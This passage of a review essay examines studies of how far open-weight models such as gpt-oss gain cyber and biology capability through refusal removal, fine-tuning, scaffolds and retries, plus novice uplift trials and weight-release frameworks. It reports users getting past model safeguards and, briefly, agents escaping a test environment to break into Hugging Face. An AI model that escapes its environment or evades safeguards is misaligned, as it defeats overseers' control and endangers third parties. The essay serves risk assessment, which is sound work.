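- **A redesigned scaffold.** The model proposed changes to its own scaffold, which raised the single-attempt score from 55% to 63%.
- **Self-training.** The team trained the model on 33 of its own successful runs. The text reports a consistent improvement on the test challenges after five passes through this data, but the counts show a slight fall, from 55% to 53%.

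The unmodified agent scores both 55% and 58% in these results, so differences of two or three points mean little. The headline figure of 40% is a relative gain, from 58% to 81%, which is an increase of 23 percentage points.

Like OpenAI's, the published 95% intervals cover only the variation between attempts at the same challenges, so they are too narrow for predicting results on other challenges. Each of the 36 challenges is worth 2.8 percentage points. If they were a random sample of similar challenges, an agent that solved 29 of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 65% to 90%. For the redesigned scaffolds, the team charted the best average found so far, which tends to overstate the gain because which version scores best depends partly on luck.

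### One attempt or many

The 40% figure compares one attempt before the changes with many attempts after them. OpenAI gave gpt-oss 12 attempts at each challenge both before and after training, so retries raised both scores and did not count as a gain.

Most of the improvement in the Princeton results disappears under OpenAI's rule. With ten attempts at each challenge, the agent solved 80.6% of the challenges without revised instructions and 81.4% with them, a difference of less than a third of a challenge. The largest advantage at any number of attempts up to ten was 2.4 points, at five attempts. Wei and colleagues conclude that revised instructions carry the highest risk of the five changes, but in these results revising the instructions adds little to repeated attempts.

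For an attacker with only one attempt, the redesigned scaffold produced the largest measured gain once the agent had 20 turns, about 8 points.

The number of attempts also affects comparisons with studies that trained models on security exercises. Most of those studies scored a single attempt, so their results include gains in reliability that pass@12 does not show. Training can even lower the score when many attempts are allowed. When Wei and colleagues doubled the amount of self-training, the model did better on the development challenges with a single attempt but worse with many, because its attempts had become more alike.

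Relative gains can also make small improvements look large. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) reports a 120% improvement from a new scaffold on 200 university-level challenges, but the number solved rose from 8 to 18, or five percentage points. The researchers took the baseline of 8 from an earlier paper instead of running it themselves.

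### Easy and hard challenges

InterCode is an easy test by current standards. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* reports that GPT-4 solved 40 of InterCode's 100 challenges when researchers introduced the set in 2023. OpenAI, by contrast, measured gpt-oss's gain on professional-level challenges.

Wei and colleagues also tested some of their changes on harder sets of challenges, using the same model and scaffold. Raising the limit from 10 turns to 30 added 10 points on the high-school challenges, but only 0.9 on 200 university-level ones and 1.3 (about half a challenge) on the 40 professional-level ones in Cybench. An agent that lacks a necessary skill will usually fail however many turns it gets. Extra attempts did raise scores on the harder sets, according to the team's charts. The team tested the other three changes only on the high-school challenges.

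Difficulty does not explain everything, because Zhuo and colleagues achieved larger gains on Cybench through training.

### Whether a less trained model has more room to improve

OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively with reinforcement learning before release, and Wallace and colleagues think this is why further security training added so little. They also think its measured performance on AI research is probably close to what it could achieve, because it has already been trained on many software engineering and research tasks. On this view, the older and much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder still made mistakes that were easy to correct.

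The Princeton failure counts give this some support. About 18% of the unmodified agent's failures on the test challenges came from badly formatted output that the scaffold could not read. The redesigned scaffold eliminated these failures, and they became rare when the agent had ten attempts. A model thoroughly trained in tool use should make fewer such mistakes, although gpt-oss still made some.

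A better test is to give several models the same extra training, as Zhuo and colleagues did with eight open models in the Cyber-Zero study. The table shows the percentage of challenges that the three largest solved in one attempt, before and after training. SWE-agent-LM is a version of Qwen2.5-Coder that other researchers had already trained for software engineering.

| Model, all 32 billion parameters | High-school level | University level | Professional level |
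|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 65.9 → 82.4 | 4.7 → 13.5 | 5.0 → 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 68.1 → 71.4 | 4.7 → 9.9 | 10.0 → 15.0 |
| SWE-agent-LM | 34.1 → 71.4 | 4.2 → 6.8 | 5.0 → 17.5 |

SWE-agent-LM started lowest on the high-school challenges and gained the most, as the explanation predicts. But it had more practice with tools than Qwen2.5-Instruct. It may have scored low at first because it was unfamiliar with the test software, as seemed likely for the smaller model in the same family.

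The results for Qwen3 and Qwen2.5-Instruct are harder to fit to the explanation that weaker models generally gain more. The two scored about the same on the high-school challenges before training, yet training improved Qwen3, the newer model, five times as much. On the university-level challenges, larger models gained more. Training added 4.7 points to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, 7.3 to the 14-billion one and 8.8 to the 32-billion one, and Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern. The models attempted each challenge only once, so chance could account for some of these differences.

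A strong model can also improve a lot if it lacks a specific working habit. Yang and colleagues' 397-billion-parameter model nearly doubled its CyberGym score after learning a systematic way to analyse software flaws. Room to improve therefore seems to depend on which correctable faults a model still has, and its overall strength is a poor guide to those faults. OpenAI's explanation for gpt-oss is plausible but untested. A test would need to give the same security training to versions of one model that differ only in how much reinforcement learning they have already had, and none of these studies did this.

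### Expectations in 2023

The idea that a model can improve greatly with little extra training predates these experiments. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five kinds of improvement: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Because the original studies used different tests, the paper converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain". Suppose developers train a model with an amount of computing C and then improve it. If reaching the same score by training alone would have taken a larger amount, C′, the gain is C′/C.

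In one example, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 answers to each mathematics problem, and a trained checker picked the best. It outperformed a model with 175 billion parameters that answered without a checker. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computing to train, so the compute-equivalent gain was more than 26. However, the method also increased the computing needed to answer each question about 200 times.

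Most of the improvements gave a gain above 5, and some gave a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. Teaching a model to browse used about 0.01% and gave a gain of more than 13 on a question-answering test.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Developers tend to report the tests on which their methods do well. A high estimate may also mean only that extra training hardly helps on a particular test. For one combination of data and voting, the formula used by Davidson's team gave a gain of 1.2 million in mathematics, and they acknowledged that some of their estimates were implausibly high.

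Since then, developers have built many of these improvements into models before release. For example, gpt-oss's starting score already included gains from step-by-step reasoning and tool use that an outsider might have added to a model in 2023. Voting, which featured in some of the largest estimates, did not help gpt-oss in biology.

The suggestion that larger models often benefit more has held up better. It is consistent with the university-level results above and with the AI Security Institute's finding that newer models make better use of large token budgets. The low costs are a less reliable guide to what an adversary might spend, because OpenAI assumed a budget that is probably far more than 1% of the cost of training gpt-oss-120b.

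### The reported gains side by side

The table gives the gain from each step in percentage points. For biology, OpenAI applied the steps in order, so each of its figures is the change from the previous version of the model.

| Step | Domain and test | Model | Metric | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | Biology, long-form questions | gpt-oss-120b | Rubric score | +62.5 | Wallace and colleagues |
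| Removing refusals | Biology, three other tests | gpt-oss-120b | Accuracy | −4.0 to +0.7 | Wallace and colleagues |
| Adding a browser | Biology, four tests | gpt-oss-120b | Test score | +0.9 to +8.4 | Wallace and colleagues |
| Adding biology data | Biology, four tests | gpt-oss-120b | Test score | +0.3 to +4.6 | Wallace and colleagues |
| Voting | Biology, tacit knowledge | gpt-oss-120b | Consensus@k | No gain | Wallace and colleagues |
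| Reinforcement learning with tools | Cyber, professional CTF | gpt-oss-120b | Pass@12 | Slight, may be chance | Wallace and colleagues |
| Imitation, or selecting among candidates | Cyber, CTF | gpt-oss-120b | Challenges solved | At most +4 each | Wallace and colleagues |
| Ten attempts instead of one | Cyber, high-school CTF | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | At least one success | +22.5 | Wei and colleagues |
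| Ten attempts with revised instructions | Cyber, high-school CTF | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | At least one success | +26.4 | Wei and colleagues |
| 30 turns instead of 10 | Cyber, high-school CTF | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | One attempt | +10.0 | Wei and colleagues |
| 30 turns instead of 10 | Cyber, harder CTF | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | One attempt | +0.9 to +1.3 | Wei and colleagues |
| Redesigned scaffold | Cyber, high-school CTF | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | One attempt | About +8 | Wei and colleagues |
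| Self-training | Cyber, high-school CTF | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | One attempt | −1.7 to −1.1 | Wei and colleagues |
| Imitation of simulated runs | Cyber, 323 CTF challenges | Qwen3, 32 billion | One attempt | +11.4 | Zhuo and colleagues |
| Imitation of real runs | Cyber, 323 CTF challenges | Qwen3, 32 billion | One attempt | +9.9 | Zhuo and colleagues |
| Imitation | Cyber, CyberGym | Qwen 3.5, 397 billion | One attempt | +28.5 | Yang and colleagues |
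| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Cyber, 12 Linux exercises | Qwen3, 4 billion | One attempt | +52.5 | Normann and colleagues |
| 50 million tokens instead of 10 million | Cyber, AISI's tasks | Several closed models | Tasks solved | About +8 | AISI |

These gains cannot be added together. Adding the two ten-attempt gains to the Princeton agent's starting score of 58% would give 107%. Those two gains overlap because revising the instructions already involves trying again. Gains from a browser and from biology data can also overlap if both supply the same fact.

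The gain from one step can also depend on another. A larger token budget helps little if the model loses track of its earlier work, but a scaffold that summarises that work can make the extra tokens useful. The gain from doing both could then exceed the sum of the two separate gains. Davidson and colleagues expected that improvements targeting the same task would more often produce a combined gain smaller than the sum, but they had too little data to check.

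To separate the effects, researchers would have to test every combination of steps on the same model and tasks. Five steps, each either used or left out, make 32 combinations. OpenAI added its biology steps in a single order, while Wei and colleagues mostly changed one thing at a time from the same starting point. Several other rows show the combined gain from multiple changes. Part of Yang and colleagues' 28.5-point gain, for example, came from the scaffold.

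### Whether OpenAI's estimate is too low

OpenAI used small training datasets and simple scaffolds and did no further pretraining, any of which could make its estimate too low. Further pretraining may matter because many harmful capabilities depend more on combining knowledge than on reasoning, as Wallace and colleagues note.

The team also had advantages that few outsiders share, including OpenAI's training software, an unreleased model to imitate, and the browsing data behind the company's Deep Research product. An adversary with the same data and tools but weaker training methods would probably do worse.

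These advantages offset the limitations only where the training method is the main obstacle. In biology, the main obstacle may well be a lack of data that only specialists can write and check, which better training software cannot supply. The estimate could therefore be too low for a group with good laboratory records, even one that is worse at machine learning. That group would still need to improve the model a lot at finding errors in laboratory procedures, where gpt-oss was weakest.

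In cybersecurity, the scaffold and the computing budget are more likely to have caused underestimation. The trained gpt-oss scored only 3 points below o3 on the professional challenges, and a more elaborate scaffold than OpenAI's might raise its score by that much. The same scaffold would probably help o3 too, so a fair comparison would give it to both models.

The estimate also becomes less informative as better open models appear. An adversary in 2026 could start with a newer model than gpt-oss, such as the one Yang and colleagues trained. OpenAI's experiments cannot show how far such a model could improve.

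## What the gains mean for real attacks and for decisions to release weights

A model that scores higher on a test is more dangerous only if the improvement helps someone cause harm. That depends on what people can do in a laboratory with the model's biology advice, and on whether its cyberattacks work on an actively defended network.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices carry out complex laboratory work. In summer 2025, the researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests.

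Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no procedure, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

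The trial had too few successes to measure the effect of AI precisely. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, that interval corresponds to between about 1.6% and 17% succeeding with AI. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect.

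Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they got there about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps recorded. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis. Still, it makes a very large effect unlikely for these models and users.

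Participants often had trouble getting accurate help from the models, which frequently gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials when they were assembling DNA. Novices may not know enough to catch such mistakes in a confident answer, as a specialist might. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show hand movements that are hard to describe in text.

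The trial is more relevant to OpenAI's High threshold in biology than the written tests are, because the threshold concerns practical help for novices. The AI group could use o3, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally scored no better than o3 on OpenAI's biology tests. This gives some reassurance that gpt-oss would not have made many novices competent virologists in 2025.

The results from Hong and colleagues give much less reassurance about a determined group. The team warns that they may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. Participants had four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The team also notes that newer AI tools built for biology make fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing procedures, the tasks participants had trouble with. An adversary could use such tools, or recruit people with laboratory experience.

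However, the trial left out some obstacles that a real group would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and did the tasks separately, without having to combine the results into one project.

### Larger gains on a computer

Novices gained far more from AI when the whole task took place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, including the four SecureBio tests that OpenAI had used on gpt-oss. With AI, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The team had scores from experts working without AI for four of the sets, and novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

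The two studies used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models cannot explain the difference. The physical work probably explains much of it. A written problem requires only a correct answer, but in a laboratory someone also has to carry out the procedure, and a single contaminated sample can ruin several days of work even if every decision was correct.

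The two ratios also measure different things. A rise in accuracy from 5% to 21% is about a fourfold gain, but most of the answers are still wrong. In the small study on computer tasks, ten people did the multiple-choice and short written problems, alternating between working with and without AI, and another 47 with programming experience typically did one longer task each. The comparison with experts may also favour the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

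Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. Novices therefore fail to use some of a model's ability, and they may lose more of it in the laboratory. As people get better at working with AI, they may recover some of that ability without any change to the model's weights. For the same reason, a small gain on a written test is weak evidence of a practical gain. OpenAI's biology data raised gpt-oss's scores by about 2 points on average, and a laboratory trial would need an enormous number of participants to detect the effect of so small a change.

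Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. If that was typical of closed models in 2025, the 62.5-point jump in gpt-oss's long-form score overstates how much removing an open model's refusals added to what an adversary could already obtain.

### Networks without defenders

Security exercises leave out most of what defenders do. AISI compared open and closed models on its own exercises in July 2026 and published the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It acknowledges that its cyber ranges have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alert. The attacks also start inside the network, so the ranges do not test whether a model could break in.

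Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes similar gaps in the company's tests of an open-weight coding model. The tests included neither people responding to an attack nor a realistic company network with login systems, barriers between machines and software that monitors for suspicious behaviour. On a defended network, an early mistake may lead defenders to disconnect the machine the model is using.

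Meta's results also show that a model can complete many steps of an attack without completing the attack. Meta tested four open models, including gpt-oss-120b, on ten practice machines. It told the models what kinds of weakness to look for, and whenever a model failed a step, Meta supplied the result so that the model could try the next one. The models completed between 41% and 54% of the steps on average, but none fully broke into any machine in ten attempts.

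These omissions mean that exercise scores probably overstate what a model could do alone against a well-defended organisation. The scores are a better guide to attacks on poorly defended organisations, where there may be nobody watching the alerts. The tests also measure models working alone, whereas Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic cyber harm to come from skilled attackers who use AI to work on a larger scale. Such attackers could take over when the model gets stuck, so a model that completes half the steps might save them a lot of time even though it scores zero for completed attacks.

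Skills measured in exercises can still carry over to real networks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But the agents ran on closed models, so the incident does not show what open-weight models can do.

### OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss

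By the time OpenAI released gpt-oss, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had described a "high-level consensus" among experts that open weights should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond what is already available. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little about a model once its weights are public.

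Wallace and colleagues considered both absolute and marginal risk. The comparison with o3 suggested that gpt-oss was below the High capability threshold even after malicious fine-tuning, and in biology the fine-tuned version was only slightly better than other open models. At least one of those models matched or nearly matched the released version of gpt-oss on most of the tests. They concluded that the release might add a little biological capability to what was already available, but would not significantly advance the frontier.

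The argument about marginal risk is strong when an adversary could easily use another model instead. Withholding a model prevents very little harm if one that gives the same help is already on thousands of computers. But similar test scores do not guarantee that two models are equally useful to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored other differences, such as how easy a model is to run or fine-tune. If two models have the same score but one is cheaper, an attacker can make more attempts with it for the same money.

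Whether the existing alternative is open or closed also matters. If a closed model can do everything a new open model can but usually refuses to help with attacks, the release adds no new capability but may still give attackers much more help. OpenAI allowed for this by assuming that an adversary could get around o3's refusals. That assumption was reasonable given what Zhang and colleagues' participants reported in 2025, but it becomes less reasonable as closed models get better at refusing.

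The main objection to relying on marginal risk is that small steps add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reaches High at a score of 80 and the best open model scores 60. Five developers in turn release a model that scores four points more than the previous best. Each can truthfully claim that its model barely advanced the frontier, but the fifth model scores 80 and so reaches High.

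Wallace and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and expect that even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. Continuing to release models safely would then probably require new ways to prevent harmful fine-tuning and more investment in society's defences.

When developers judge new open-weight models against those already released, the baseline can rise with each release. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models. Meta then used gpt-oss as one of three baselines for its own Code World Model, and concluded that its model was unlikely to add meaningful risk. Meta's model did not advance the frontier, because it generally scored at or below the level of the baselines. But a slightly stronger model could have passed a similar test and become the baseline for the next release.

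A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's definition of High in biology with its 2021 baseline, avoids this problem. But a fixed limit is hard to set, and it restrains only the developers who accept it. If a company withholds its model while a rival publishes an equally capable one, it gives up the benefits of release without preventing much harm. Yet if every company reasons this way, each can use the others' releases to justify its own. A fixed limit therefore works best when the leading developers share it.

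### Open models in 2026

AISI's July 2026 study covered two newer open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. For each, AISI looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also tests advanced models, did a similar comparison for GLM-5.2. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026.

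| Open model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | A 32-step cyber range | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months | AISI |
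| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's overall tests | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |

AISI estimates the gap between open and closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. This estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the 32-step cyber range than a closed model released seven months earlier. AISI treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. On the short tasks, it found the same matches between open and closed models when it raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per attempt, so the result does not depend on the lower limit.

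These gaps describe the past. Two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has seen. If open models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, they would match those two between August and November 2026, but AISI says its results do not predict whether open models will do so.

The newer open models also refuse very little. SaferAI, a non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks, while Claude refused so often that SaferAI could not finish testing it on cyber. The capability gap between the two on that test is therefore uncertain, but GLM-5.2 clearly gives users more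 help with such tasks. In its full assessment, CAISI likewise found that GLM-5.2 would help develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison.

The cost of an attempt has also fallen. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at an AISI range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A user could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude, although each would probably get less far.

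OpenAI's 2025 conclusion about gpt-oss therefore does not apply to these newer models. The comparison with o3 cannot be used to clear a model such as GLM-5.2, which performs like closed models released long after o3. The finding that further training added little in cybersecurity may not apply either, because Yang and colleagues substantially improved a 2026 open model. The newer models may still be below the High threshold after fine-tuning, but only testing would show whether they are.

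The verdict on gpt-oss has probably become easier to defend. Anyone who wants an open model for cyber attacks can now download a better one, so gpt-oss adds less to the total risk than it did in August 2025.

Evidence since AISI's study is mixed. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. It did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of its choice, on any of the flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20. Open models may thus be only a few months behind on typical tasks but much further behind on the hardest ones, which could matter most for attacks on well-protected software.

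Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and said it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Both companies have a commercial interest in how people see the model, since Z.ai benefits if it looks powerful and OpenAI sells access to closed competitors.

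### What developers test before release

Few developers of open models have followed OpenAI's example. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They argue that developers still rely on methods designed for closed models, and they propose four approaches suited to the risks of open weights. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

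Meta, for example, left malicious fine-tuning out of its tests of Code World Model because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. But a non-expert can download a version that someone else has fine-tuned.

Leaving out this step may also have distorted Meta's comparison. On some security challenges, gpt-oss-120b described a general strategy instead of carrying it out. Meta thinks this may partly explain why it solved none of the hardest challenges in Cybench. Overall, gpt-oss-120b solved 11 of the 40 challenges and Meta's model solved 10. Training both models to attempt every step might have raised either score and changed which model scored higher. Meta accepts that a fuller evaluation would include malicious fine-tuning, and it plans to add this in future reports.

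Government testing has not made up for this. AISI did not try to improve the open models for its July study, and says its results probably underestimate their capabilities slightly. CAISI tested how well GLM-5.2's safeguards resist cleverly worded prompts, but not how well they resist changes to the weights. Tse and colleagues say selected security partners evaluated GLM-5.3's safety before Z.ai released the weights, but they do not mention adversarial fine-tuning.

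Better tests would still leave some doubt. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A developer therefore has to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable before it releases a model's weights, because it cannot reverse the release.

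### Release frameworks and the benefits of openness

Tse and colleagues, from the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, propose a way to make that decision. They sort models into three zones:

- Green: the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions that someone has modified to cause harm. The developer can publish the weights.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with further precautions. The developer can release the model in stages, give access only to approved users, or offer it through an online service while it evaluates whether to publish the weights.
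- Red: the model has crossed a limit for unacceptable risk, for example in biology or cybersecurity. The developer suspends or postpones the release.

The developer places a model by considering what it can do after modification, who might misuse it, where people will use it and how well society can withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower capability level than a closed one, because the developer cannot monitor it or ban users. They also say that developers must run worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning before release. Meta's tests of Code World Model were incomplete by that standard.

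Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the closed frontier, and lighter measures for those well below it. This fits poorly with their framework's warning that small increases in risk can build up over several releases. The closed frontier keeps rising, so an open model could be well below OpenAI's Astra, for example, and still be dangerous. The framework's fixed red limits would be a better basis than distance from the frontier for deciding how thoroughly to test a model.

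Society's ability to cope is also hard to use as a test for releasing open weights. A developer may judge that its own country can withstand the harm, but people anywhere can download the model, so the test depends on how well the least prepared countries could cope.

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Selected security partners tested it first, then other users gained access through Z.ai's service, and the weights were released last. Since Z.ai helped write the framework, their account is not an independent assessment of how well the process worked.

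A staged release gives defenders some time to prepare, and the developer can still change its mind after seeing how people use the model. Once it publishes the weights, it loses the controls that made the earlier stages safer. The delay therefore reduces the eventual risk only if defenders use it to fix weaknesses, or if the developer is willing to cancel the release. Two weeks may be enough to fix some urgent flaws, but it is very little time for hospitals or local governments that take months to update their software.

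Tse and colleagues set the benefits of open weights against these risks. People can adapt a model to languages and specialised work that large companies neglect, and outside researchers can check a developer's claims. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Much of the evidence on how training changes cyber capability also exists because researchers could download models and train them.

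Open models can help defenders directly. A security team can adapt an open model to its own systems, and can keep working if a provider withdraws access or a closed model refuses to help, as Hugging Face found after its break-in. A defender who finds a flaw in widely used software can also protect everyone who installs the fix.

It is uncertain whether these benefits outweigh the help to attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, argues that the defensive case for openness is becoming less clear because an attacker needs only one working flaw, while defenders have to protect against all of them. Attackers can also retry when an unreliable model fails, but a hospital cannot let the same model make untested changes to critical systems. The paper cites early expert polling suggesting that AI may favour attackers in the short term.

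Defenders can sometimes benefit from AI without open weights. AISI argues that because open models lag behind closed ones, defenders with access to the best closed models have time to prepare before attackers get similar capabilities without safeguards. This helps only defenders who have that access and whose requests the models do not refuse. Developers of closed models could therefore weaken one of the main arguments for open release by giving more defenders access to versions that refuse less.

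The argument that open models help defenders is probably weaker in biology than in cybersecurity. Defenders can often fix a software flaw within days and send the fix to millions of computers, but a vaccine takes much longer to develop, produce and distribute. An open model that helps attackers and defenders equally might be acceptable in cybersecurity but too dangerous in biology. Anyone who downloads the weights gets both sets of capabilities, so the developer has to base the release decision on the more dangerous field.
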